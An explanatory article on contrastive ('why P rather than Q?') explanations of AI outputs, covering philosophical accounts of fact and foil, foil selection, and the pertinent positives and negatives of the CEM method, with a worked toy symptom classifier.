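# Contrastive explanation of AI outputs: methods that answer "why P rather than Q?"

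## What a "why this rather than that" question asks

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An ordinary explanation answers "Why P?", where P is a model's output, such as a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. A contrastive explanation answers "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is another output the model could have given. Researchers call P the fact and Q the foil, and a contrastive explanation identifies what led the model to give P instead of Q.

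The question is older than today's machine learning. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, traces it back to MYCIN, a medical expert system with hand-written rules that let users ask "Why didn't you do X?". Some newer methods answer the same question about neural networks with a heat map over an image, and others with an altered input. Comparing these methods requires some idea of what makes a good answer, and most of the thinking on that comes from philosophy and psychology.

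### Fact and foil

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean several things. The questioner may wonder why she didn't leave the door closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door. Whether an answer is good depends on which foil the questioner has in mind, even though Elizabeth's motives stay the same. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is a closed door, but a bad one if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is just as good a reason for that.

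An answer can also be too narrow for its question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine Elmo drinking a glass of water. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, and his hatred of tea explains why he drank water rather than tea. Neither reason answers the other question. Jacovi and Goldberg apply this to classifiers, arguing that an explanation of a predicted class is hard to understand on its own and should contrast that class with another.

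Philosophers had worked out much of this by the 1980s. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" is several questions in one. The chapter *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* lists them: why Adam rather than Brad, why the apple rather than the pear, and why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast class. The psychologist Denis Hilton made the same point in 1990, writing that "one does not explain events per se", only why the puzzling event happened in this case and not in some contrast case.

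Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller reviews, do not accept that every why-question has an implied foil. They think that people who are merely curious often want a plain causal explanation, and that people ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them.

### Lipton's difference condition

An event has far more causes than people want in an explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton begins *Making a Difference* with a fire that was caused by both oxygen and a spark, though normally only the spark explains it. In his next example, a peasant in India blames a famine on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not keeping food in reserve. Both can be right, since the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

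So the foil determines which causes to mention, but there is disagreement about how. One proposal is to explain P in the usual way and then observe that P ruled out Q. The philosopher Dennis Temple similarly held in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?". Lipton objects that the choice of foil would then make no difference to the explanation, since whatever explained why Johnson rather than Christie won a race would also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won it. But if the race was held at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams perform well and Christie doesn't, the altitude explains Johnson's win over Christie but not over Williams.

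David Lewis's 1986 proposal was better. It explains why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. His example was a trip he made to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, but his wish to see good friends does not, because he had good friends in Oxford too. Lipton gave a counterexample. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his actual trip and would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. It would therefore pass Lewis's test, but it would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

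Lipton's repair, from the 1990 article *Contrastive Explanation*, is the difference condition. The article starts from the view that explaining something means giving its causes. As Miller quotes the condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The history of not-Q is whatever actually led up to Q not happening. If Oxford sent no invitation, the corresponding event is absent and the invitation from Monash explains the trip. If Oxford did send one, the condition correctly rules out that explanation.

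Lipton also requires the fact and foil to have a "largely similar history", so that the differences stand out; otherwise it is unclear where to start. Miller gives the example of an algorithm that labels a photograph as a crow. Someone who asks why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the thing is a bird. An answer that lists beak, feathers, wings and feet is useless, because magpies have all of them. A good answer gives the difference, which is the magpie's white colouring. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, an earlier version of the same paper, adds that people are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?".

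One attraction of contrastive explanations is that they require less knowledge than complete ones. Suppose an algorithm has labelled an insect as a bee, and all we know about the insect is that it has four wings. That is enough to explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly", since flies have two wings, but it isn't enough for a complete explanation of the label.

The condition has gaps, and Lipton lists several. It is not clear what makes an absent event a "corresponding" one. Cambridge, like Oxford, didn't invite Lewis, but that has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. The condition also doesn't settle which differences to cite when fact and foil differ in many ways. The most awkward gap for AI is that the condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two runners or two years. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer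 rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer where that rise in temperature was absent. A question about one output of one model usually has the same problem, because there was one input and one run, and the foil never happened.

### Miller's review

These ideas reached most AI researchers through Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne. His 2019 journal article reviewed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller complained that people who built explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades.

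Miller drew four findings from that literature. People ask for explanations relative to a foil. They expect one or two causes out of many, and their biases affect which ones they pick. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. And explaining is a social act, in which the explainer considers what the other person already believes. Experiments with AI systems provide separate evidence on how well the claim about foils holds.

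Miller observed that most work in the field had stopped at causal attribution, which means extracting the causes of a decision and displaying them, and that researchers who did take up contrastive questions mostly failed to give contrastive answers. They explained P in full and Q in full, and left the user to find the difference. Miller also pointed out that someone who names a foil shows which part of the model they don't understand, so the explainer can leave out the rest.

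### Logits, softmax and the symptom classifier

A classifier typically ends its computation with one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the output. A language model works the same way on a larger scale, with one logit for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

A classifier that is small enough to work out by hand makes the differences between methods easy to see. Call it the symptom classifier. It has three inputs, fever, cough and sputum (the phlegm that a patient coughs up), each of which is 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 if not. It has three logits:

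- flu = 2 × fever + cough
- pneumonia = 2 × fever + cough + 3 × sputum − 1
- cold = cough + 0.5

The weights have no medical basis. For a patient with a fever and a cough but no sputum, the logits are 3 for flu, 2 for pneumonia and 1.5 for a cold, so the model outputs flu.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Here the three powers are about 20.1, 7.4 and 4.5, which add up to 32.0, so the probabilities are about 0.63 for flu, 0.23 for pneumonia and 0.14 for a cold. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Flu is about 2.7 times as probable as pneumonia because its logit is higher by 1, and the ratio would be the same if the two logits were 103 and 102. Cough adds 1 to all three logits in this classifier, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

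A gradient measures how fast an output number changes as you change each input slightly and hold the others fixed. For the flu logit, the gradient is 2 for fever, 1 for cough and 0 for sputum, which are the weights in the formula. A deep network has no formula that short, and its gradient varies with the input values, but software can compute it for any given set of values.

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output number. One simple method multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. For the patient's flu logit, this gives 2 to fever, 1 to cough and 0 to sputum. These scores account exactly for the logit of 3, but they answer "Why flu?" without comparing flu with a foil. They also attribute a third of the logit to cough, which doesn't help distinguish between any of these illnesses.

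To bring in a foil, one can subtract its logit from the logit of the fact. The result is the logit difference, and much of it cancels:

- flu − pneumonia = 1 − 3 × sputum
- flu − cold = 2 × fever − 0.5

The same recipe, applied to these differences, gives the patient quite different scores.

| | Flu logit | Flu minus pneumonia | Flu minus cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever (present) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cough (present) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
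| Sputum (absent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Fever separates flu from a cold, because flu leads by 1.5 with the fever but would trail by 0.5 without it. Fever does not separate flu from pneumonia, because it adds 2 to both. So "because of the fever" does not answer a doctor who asks "Why flu rather than pneumonia?", just as the reason given for Elizabeth's action did not answer the person who expected her to turn on the air conditioning.

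The contrast with a cold fits Lipton's condition because fever raised the score for flu, and nothing corresponding went into the score for a cold. The contrast with pneumonia fits less well. None of the patient's symptoms favours flu over pneumonia. Flu is ahead because pneumonia starts a point behind and the patient has no sputum, the one symptom that could make up the gap. The attribution does not show this. It gives sputum a 0, as it must for any feature whose value is 0, even though the gradient of the difference with respect to sputum is −3 and the doctor would want to know that its absence mattered.

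### Three questions under one name

"Why P rather than Q?" asks why, in a single case, the system produced P (the fact) instead of Q (the foil). It is easily confused with the question of what change to the input would have produced Q. A counterfactual explanation answers that second question by giving a small change to the input that would have changed the output, often to a chosen foil.

Even in the symptom classifier, the reason for getting P rather than Q can differ from the change that would produce Q, because the reason only has to account for the gap between those two classes, while the change has to make Q, the foil, beat every other class as well. For a patient with only a cough, the logits are 1 for flu, 0 for pneumonia and 1.5 for a cold, so the output is a cold. It is a cold rather than pneumonia because the patient has neither fever nor sputum, either of which would have put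 pneumonia ahead of the cold. But adding a fever would not change the output to pneumonia. It would raise pneumonia to 2 and flu to 3, so the classifier would return flu. Adding sputum would give pneumonia.

Miller finds that most methods for answering why-not questions give users counterfactuals without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil. Miller grants that using this difference may be trivial for an algorithm, but considers it crucial for helping people understand a decision.

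The remaining question is why one case gave P while a similar case gave Q. Miller calls it bi-factual, meaning that both outcomes happened. It arises when a model treats two similar inputs differently or when an updated model gives a new answer to an old input. Miller cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2019) in which some clinicians using AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed such requests.

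In the symptom classifier example, the original patient has a fever and a cough. Suppose a second patient has a cough and sputum but no fever, with logits of 1, 3 and 1.5, so the output is pneumonia. The patients differ in both fever and sputum, but only the sputum changes the gap between flu and pneumonia, from 1 in favour of flu to 2 in favour of pneumonia. Merely listing the patients' differences would include the fever as well. This kind of question also suits Lipton's condition best, because there are two actual histories to compare.

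The literature uses terms such as "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently, so a method's name is a poor guide to which question it answers. Miller (2021) calls the plain "Why P rather than Q?" a "counterfactual question", while the 2018 version of the paper calls it an "alternative" question and the bi-factual kind "congruent". *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* distinguishes contrastive explanations, which justify why the output is not different, from counterfactual ones, which show how it could be changed. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which works in formal logic, likewise defines reasons and changes separately. *ReasonX* (2026), however, uses "contrastive explanation" for a data instance that resembles the original but gets a different prediction, which most others call a counterfactual.

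## How the foil gets chosen

A method that answers "Why P rather than Q?" needs both a fact, P, and a foil, Q. The fact is the model's output. But people often ask only "Why flu?" without naming a foil, so someone or something has to supply one.

If "Why P?" is read by default as "Why P rather than not-P?", a full answer would have to give every cause of P, an objection Miller reports from Lipton. "Not-P" is also vague, since it covers every possible foil at once.

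### Asking the user or reading the scores

The simplest solution is to let the user name the foil. One method that allows this comes from van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*. It trains a small decision tree on inputs similar to the one in question, so that the tree separates the foil class from all the others. The explanation consists of the tests that the input would have to pass to reach the nearest branch for the foil. In a sample dialogue, the user asks why a flower is "Setosa" and not "Versicolor", and the answer is a threshold for petal width and another for sepal width. (The dialogue seems to have the two species the wrong way round, since setosa is the one with narrow petals.)

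When the user names the foil, the method answers the question they asked, as long as the model has a class for that foil. The symptom classifier has no class for a healthy patient, so a doctor who expected "nothing wrong" can't use that as the foil.

In all their tests, though, van der Waa and colleagues used the model's second most likely class as the foil. They admit that this may not be the contrast the user wants, and suggest that a system could learn from feedback which foil people mean. Using the runner-up changes the question to why the model ranked its top class above the next one. A developer looking for weak spots may well want to know that, but a user who can't see the scores has no reason to be thinking of the runner-up. For the patient with a fever and a cough, the explanation would contrast the diagnosis with pneumonia, even if the doctor was wondering about a cold.

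Other methods let the search determine the foil. They look for the smallest change that produces any output other than P, and that output becomes the foil. They therefore answer the question "What is the easiest way to get something other than P?" The resulting foil can be arbitrary. For the same patient, adding sputum changes the output to pneumonia, and removing the fever changes it to a cold. Since each is a single change, the details of the search determine which one the user hears about.

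The foil can also be all the other classes at once, which makes the question "Why P rather than all the other classes?" In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested a method that does this and gives more weight to the more probable classes. For this patient, the answer would mix the missing sputum with the fever, without showing which of them counts against which illness. Researchers who study a language model's mistakes also have to choose a foil, from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

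### What a list of classes can't supply

These options all take the foil from the model's own list of classes. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the usual setup, in which a network assigns a probability to each of N classes and the fact is the most probable class. The other N − 1 classes are possible foils, and they can be used without changing the input.

The list is convenient, but it covers only one of the three kinds of contrast in a typology by Van Bouwel and Weber, which Miller reports:

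- Property contrast: why does object a have property P rather than property Q?
- Object contrast: why does object a have property P, while object b has property Q?
- Time contrast: why does object a have property P at one time and property Q at another?

Miller's running example is a program that identifies arthropods in pictures. "Why is this image a beetle rather than a spider?" is a property contrast, and a good answer is that the animal has six legs. "Why is image J a fly while image K is a beetle?" is an object contrast. The answer is that the animal in J has five eyes and the one in K has two. Leg count can't explain this difference, because both animals have six legs.

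A list of classes can only supply property contrasts, because every entry is another label for the same input. For an object contrast, someone has to provide a second input. A time contrast requires a record of the model's earlier output, for example when the model predicted flu for a patient on Monday and pneumonia for the same patient on Thursday. Object and time contrasts are both versions of the bi-factual question.

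### Deriving foils from conflicts and alternatives

Some systems contain more structure than a list of classes, and a method can use that structure to find a foil that nobody stated. Formal argumentation, for example, represents reasoning as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. Roughly, a set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and the set defends them against outside attacks.

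*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) illustrates this with an adapted version of a system that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent webshops. A complaint leads to an investigation, unless the complainant has retracted it. The retraction doesn't count if the police know the shop's owner. An investigation and a suspicious web address together lead to a verdict of fraud, unless the shop is registered with the chamber of commerce. The registration doesn't count if it has recently lapsed.

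Suppose the police know the owner, the registration has lapsed, and the verdict is fraud. Two arguments attack this verdict directly, one from the retracted complaint and one from the registration. If the user asks why the shop is fraudulent rather than covered by the exception for retracted complaints, the answer is that the police know the owner. If the foil is the exception for registered shops, the answer is that the registration has lapsed.

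When the user gives no foil, Borg and Bex use every argument that directly attacks the fact, so the question becomes "Why P, despite these arguments?" In this case the answer contains both reasons, which is also the complete non-contrastive explanation of the verdict, so the derived foil hasn't narrowed the explanation. Borg and Bex do not expect one strategy to work everywhere. For a yes-or-no decision on a loan, the natural foil is the opposite decision, but for a medical diagnosis it could be any other diagnosis. They see the explicit conflicts between arguments as an advantage of argumentation over other kinds of AI, and an ordinary neural classifier indeed has no list of attacks from which to derive a foil.

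*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does something similar for software agents that programmers build out of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the main example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, is not in her office (where there is also coffee) and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: it had its own card, and it prefers using that one.

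When the asker doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's method finds the actions that the agent could have taken instead and keeps every part of the explanation that is relevant to at least one of them. This cautious approach is unlikely to omit what the asker wanted, but it loses much of the brevity that makes contrastive explanations attractive. It may also suit people who are just curious and have no foil in mind, since a system that always picks a single foil would give them less than they asked for.

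### Guessing what the asker expected

A system can also try to guess the foil, for instance from mistakes people commonly make. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, built a tool that guesses the foil in a smart office where simple rules control the lights. When a user asks about a rule's action, the tool scores the other rules by how similar their conditions are to those of the rule that fired, whether the user created them, how often they fire, and how often the tool has explained them before. The rule with the best overall score supplies the foil.

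In one example, the light outside a meeting room is orange because the room is occupied. Alice wrote the rule that turns the light green when the room is free, so she gets an explanation of why it is orange instead of green. Bob wrote a rule that turns the lights blue when rain is likely at lunchtime, so he gets an explanation of why it is orange instead of blue.

The tool changes the foil but gives Alice and Bob the same reason, that sensors detected people in the room. That works for Alice, because her green light requires an empty room. It doesn't help Bob much, because if it was going to rain, the conditions for blue also held, and he still doesn't know why the light turned orange instead. There is also no evidence yet that the tool guesses foils well. Herbold and colleagues tried four test cases without users, and made up both the users' expectations and the figures for how often each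 rule had fired.

How people guess foils is a question for psychology, and researchers on human explanation were still debating it in 2020, according to Jacovi and Goldberg. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tests it directly. The paper begins with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Most of us see the mistake at once, so we must have some way of telling which foil the questioner meant.

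Besch and Gerstenberg compared three accounts of how people choose the foil. People might pick what they expected to happen beforehand, the alternative most similar to what happened, or whatever seems most likely to have happened instead once they know the outcome. They predicted that this last account, hindsight, would matter most. Hindsight can differ from prior expectation because the event itself gives people new information.

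The 200 participants, recruited in the United States, all received the same 15 vignettes, made up of five scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. Its three versions differ in whether Sally or only Frank wants cooler air, whether the window or the air conditioning works better, and whether it is hotter inside or outside.

One group of 51 people read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose whether the questioner meant why Sally instead of Frank, why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, or why she did that instead of turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups judged the same alternatives without the why-question. A group of 49 chose what could happen next, a group of 48 chose what was closest to what had happened, and a group of 52 chose what could have happened instead.

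Hindsight was the best predictor, accounting for 67% of the variation in how often people chose each foil, compared with 37% for similarity and 33% for prior expectation. In a second analysis, of people's individual choices, hindsight and similarity both predicted the foil better than random guessing among the three options, while prior expectation did worse.

Besch and Gerstenberg explain this with the version in which only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better and it is hotter outside. Beforehand, Frank seems likely to act. After we learn that Sally opened the window, we may infer that she is hot too or is doing Frank a favour, and then it is puzzling that she didn't use the air conditioning.

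I would not lean too heavily on the size of the gap.

Answers about hindsight and prior expectation were highly correlated (0.86), so they are hard to separate. "What could have happened instead?" may owe some of its lead to its similar wording to the foils, which all contained "instead". Participants also chose from three written options, whereas in speech, stress alone can show which foil is meant, as in "Why did *Sally* open the window?".

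Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same task to four language models, drawing 50 one-letter answers for each vignette and question. Each model's most common foil matched the participants' favourite in 12 of the 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random picks would match in about 5.

The models were less consistent than people across the different questions. For GPT-5.2, the model's hindsight answers accounted for 37% of the variation in its foils, compared with 31% for Llama, 16% for Mistral and 3% for Qwen. In the second analysis, none of the three kinds of judgment predicted any model's foils better than a 50-50 guess. So even the two models that often chose the same foil as people did not reliably choose the event they had said could have happened instead.

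Part of the problem may be that the models kept giving the same letter. The best model had a cross-entropy of 1.65, where lower means a closer match to the participants' choices. Spreading the answers evenly over the three options would have scored about 1.10. A model does worse than that only if it puts most of its weight on options that many people didn't choose. The models also had no room to reason before answering, and stronger ones have come out since. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that, for now, people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

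### A true answer to the wrong question

A faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what the model relied on, can still mislead if it uses the wrong foil. Suppose the doctor expected a cold and asks "Why flu?", but the system uses the runner-up, pneumonia, as the foil without saying so and answers "because there is no sputum". The doctor will probably conclude that the classifier would have chosen a cold if the patient had sputum. But sputum doesn't affect the scores for flu or a cold, and adding it would change the output to pneumonia.

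Winikoff may have seen a mismatch like this in a user study with 104 usable responses. In one scenario, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation mentioned that the first side was ready. The contrastive one was only "because I have a spatula", since its foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they hadn't considered throwing the pancake. The short explanation didn't mention throwing, so they couldn't tell which question it answered.

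Winikoff advises having users state the foil. Where that is impractical, the system can at least include the foil in its answer, as in "flu rather than pneumonia, because there is no sputum", so that the doctor can notice the mismatch and ask again. People may still want a fuller explanation. In the same study, they also preferred the full explanation for a rescue drone that was flying to its charging station, although the short one included "instead of charging the battery".

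## Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

A simple attribution overlooks absent features that matter, such as the missing sputum in the symptom classifier example. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduces the contrastive explanations method (CEM), which is designed to find such features. CEM explains a classifier's output in two parts. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features present in the input that is enough by itself to produce the same output. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features whose addition would change the output.

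Both terms come from medicine. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, whom a doctor would probably diagnose with flu rather than pneumonia. The symptoms that are present fit both illnesses, so the diagnosis depends on the missing ones. *MedCEG* (2025) includes a rubric for grading medical reasoning that reserves the top score for answers that use pertinent negatives to rule out other diagnoses. In its example, a patient with a suspected heart attack has no leg swelling and no pain on breathing, which makes a blood clot in the lung less likely. In clinical use, an absence counts against a particular rival diagnosis. CEM also looks for informative absences, but it doesn't let the user specify the rival.

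### The two searches

To find a pertinent negative, CEM starts from the input x₀ and looks for a change δ that only adds things. For a white digit on a black background, adding means brightening pixels. The search tries to make the sum of four terms as small as possible, with the scores and the autoencoder error computed for the changed input, x₀ + δ:

- c × max(score of the fact − highest score of any other class, −κ)
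- β × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …)
- δ₁² + δ₂² + …
- γ × the squared error of an autoencoder

The first term is a hinge loss. While the fact is ahead, the term is proportional to its lead, so shrinking that lead lowers the term. Once another class overtakes, the term becomes negative, and it stops falling when that class is ahead by κ, the confidence margin. At κ = 0 the term stops falling at a tie, while a larger κ favors a clear win for the other class. The constant c sets the weight of changing the class relative to the other terms.

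The next two terms form the elastic net. The sum of absolute values pushes small changes to exactly zero, which keeps the list of added features short, and the sum of squares discourages a large change to any single feature.

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress typical inputs and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs inputs poorly when they differ from its training data, so its reconstruction error serves as a penalty on unrealistic results. Setting γ to 0 removes this penalty when no good autoencoder is available.

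In the search for a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that is kept when everything else is set to zero. The hinge loss is reversed to favor a δ for which the fact scores higher than every other class, and the other terms keep δ small and realistic.

Dhurandhar and colleagues used FISTA, a standard solver, for both searches. Each round uses the model's gradients to take a small step that lowers the smooth terms. It then sets entries of δ smaller than β in magnitude to zero, moves the rest towards zero by β, and clips the result so that only permitted changes remain. With β at 0.1, they ran 1,000 rounds for each of nine values of c, starting with c at 0.1 and multiplying it by ten whenever a search failed. The solver returns the successful change with the smallest elastic-net penalty.

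This is very close to how an adversarial attack is made, which is a tiny change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted attack methods, but they point to two differences. An ordinary attack can add and remove things at the same time, whereas a pertinent negative only adds and a pertinent positive only removes. The search for a pertinent positive also tries to preserve the output, which no attack does. The autoencoder also helps distinguish these explanations from attacks, but they used it only for handwritten digits. They had too little data to train one for their test on brain scans, so only the ban on removals distinguished a pertinent negative from an attack there.

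### The patient with a fever and a cough

If this patient had only the fever, the logits would be 2 for flu, 1 for pneumonia and 0.5 for a cold, so the output would still be flu. With only the cough, the output would be a cold. The fever is therefore the pertinent positive. Sputum is the only absent symptom, and adding it raises the pneumonia logit to 5, so sputum is the pertinent negative.

The solver would reach this answer through fractional values. If s is the amount of sputum, flu leads pneumonia by 1 − 3s. With c and β both at 0.1, the minimum is at s = 0.1, where flu still leads by 0.7 and the search fails. Raising c to 1 moves s to 1/3, where the two illnesses tie, and also raising κ to 2 moves s to 1. This classifier accepts only 0 or 1, so someone has to round any fractional result.

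The pertinent negative is a good answer to "Why flu rather than pneumonia?", but the pertinent positive isn't, because fever raises both scores equally. Fever alone is "sufficient" for flu only because the test sets every other feature, including sputum, to 0. A patient with both fever and sputum would be diagnosed with pneumonia, by 4 to 2. Stricter definitions of a sufficient reason in logic require the output to stay the same whatever values the other features take.

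No pertinent negative exists for "Why flu rather than a cold?" Sputum is the only thing left to add, and adding it still leaves flu 1.5 points ahead of a cold. Removing the fever would change the diagnosis to a cold, but CEM doesn't allow removals. The pertinent positive does contain the right answer, since the fever separates flu from a cold. But a doctor who reads "flu, because of the fever and because there is no sputum" can't tell which reason answers which question.

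### How the optimiser picks the foil

CEM's hinge loss uses the highest score of any other class, so CEM is one of the methods in which the search determines the foil. In the example of the patient who has only a cough, the model's output is a cold. If the solver allows fractional symptoms, adding a quarter of a fever is enough for flu to tie with a cold, while pneumonia requires a larger change. CEM would therefore report the missing fever, with flu as the foil, even if the doctor had asked about pneumonia.

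Dhurandhar and colleagues regard this as a strength. One of their examples is an invoice that a network rated as medium risk. Small changes could have moved it towards low or high risk, and CEM chose high risk because that class was closer. The pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a government list of forbidden parties. This explains why the rating wasn't high, but a vendor would more likely ask why it wasn't low.

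The foil can also depend on the method's settings. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended CEM to colour photographs of faces in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*. The model labelled one picture as a young, smiling man. With one choice of penalties, the method added three attributes and produced an old, smiling woman as the foil. With penalties that favoured fewer additions, it added one attribute and produced a young man who was not smiling.

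The remedy is to specify the competing class in the hinge loss, which can be done in two ways. The first replaces "highest score of any other class" with the foil's score. With pneumonia as the foil, this version would accept adding a fever for the patient with only a cough, even though the classifier would then output flu. The second, stricter version requires the foil to score higher than every other class, and only adding sputum achieves that. Neither version can find a pertinent negative for flu against a cold, because no addition makes a cold score higher than flu.

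### The tests of 2018

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried CEM on three kinds of data, including handwritten digits from MNIST. Their network classified 99.4% of the test digits correctly. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line near the top that would have made it a 5, and for a 4, a line that would have made it a 9. The autoencoder made these strokes thicker and easier to recognise. It also made the pertinent positives bigger without raising the classifier's confidence, so the realistic versions were not minimal.

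The second dataset held millions of invoices from a large corporation, labelled as low, medium or high risk. Experts looked at the explanations for 45 of them, 15 from each class, and judged whether the listed features suited the classification. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of the features that LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, identified as favouring the output, and 88.2% of those from LRP, which passes the output score back through the network's layers. With 45 invoices, the pertinent positives' lead of two to four percentage points amounts to one or two invoices. The experts' approval shows that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful to the network.

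The third test used brain scans of 147 autistic and 146 other people. A single-layer network told them apart with 61% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined ten people. For four of the five people the classifier labelled autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved connections in the visual network. For all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the other five people. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research on autism, but the agreement is weak support for CEM because a classifier that is wrong almost 40% of the time may not rely on the features that neuroscientists consider important.

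On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. This is expected because the solver picks its result from candidates that already meet the relevant condition.

### Pertinent negatives as counterfactuals

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation. They define a pertinent negative as the smallest change δ for which the classifier assigns x₀ + δ to a requested class y′. The changed input is then the closest input to x₀ that the classifier assigns to y′, which is the usual definition of a counterfactual. Existing software for counterfactuals can therefore find pertinent negatives, and the user can name the foil by choosing y′.

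The argument depends on letting δ be any change, whereas Dhurandhar and colleagues allowed only additions. Every pertinent negative in their original sense is a counterfactual, but many counterfactuals don't qualify because they remove something. For the patient with a fever and a cough, for example, the counterfactual for a cold is to remove the fever.

Restricting the search to additions makes it easier to tell what the model relied on. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that counterfactual methods for images often swap content, which deletes one thing and adds another. If the output changes, it is hard to tell whether the model relied on the presence of the old content, the absence of the new, or both.

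Artelt and Hammer's results show that a pertinent positive and a pertinent negative can involve the same features. They tested their methods on four small datasets and counted the features the two had in common, since a pair that shares many features tells the user less. They call the overlap relatively small, but with logistic regression the pertinent positive kept one feature on every dataset and the overlap was also one, so the pertinent negative changed the same feature. With quadratic discriminant analysis, a classifier with curved boundaries, the average overlap equalled the average size of the pertinent positive on all four datasets. Such overlap cannot occur when features are either present or absent and the search for a pertinent negative may only add them.

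Artelt and Hammer propose a two-phase method for finding pertinent positives. The first phase minimizes the total of the remaining feature values while keeping the class the same. This switches off many features but also shrinks the ones it keeps. For our patient, it would leave just over a quarter of the fever and no cough. The second phase leaves the switched-off features alone and moves the others as close as possible to their original values, which restores the full fever. For linear classifiers, both phases are linear programs, which software can solve exactly and quickly. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the second phase cut the average distance from the original values from 0.62 to 0.01, but it made no difference on the breast cancer data.

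A linear classifier with two classes also has a shortcut if the kept features must retain their exact values. The shortcut is to multiply each feature's value by its weight, sort the results, and keep features from the top of the list until the fact has the higher score. The same method works for a single contrast in the symptom classifier. Before any symptoms are counted, flu scores half a point below a cold. Fever contributes 2 points in flu's favor, so it is enough on its own. Flu starts a point above pneumonia and needs no symptoms, so the pertinent positive is empty, which answers "Why flu rather than pneumonia?" more accurately than "because of the fever" does.

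An empty pertinent positive can also be unhelpful. The symptom classifier diagnoses a cold in someone with no symptoms, so the pertinent positive is empty for every patient it diagnoses with a cold. Artelt and Hammer suggest showing only the pertinent negative in such cases, or forcing some features to stay on.

*Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) compares explanations of the same input under an old and an updated version of a model. The comparison resembles the bi-factual question about updated models, except that both versions give the same output and only the reasons differ.

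### What counts as absent

CEM originally took a value of 0 to mean that a feature was absent, which suits a list of symptoms or an image with a black background but makes little sense for age or income. In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) therefore give each column of a table a base value, the value that carries the least information. Ideally the user supplies it. Otherwise the method uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. It then finds pertinent negatives by moving features away from their base values and pertinent positives by moving them towards those values.

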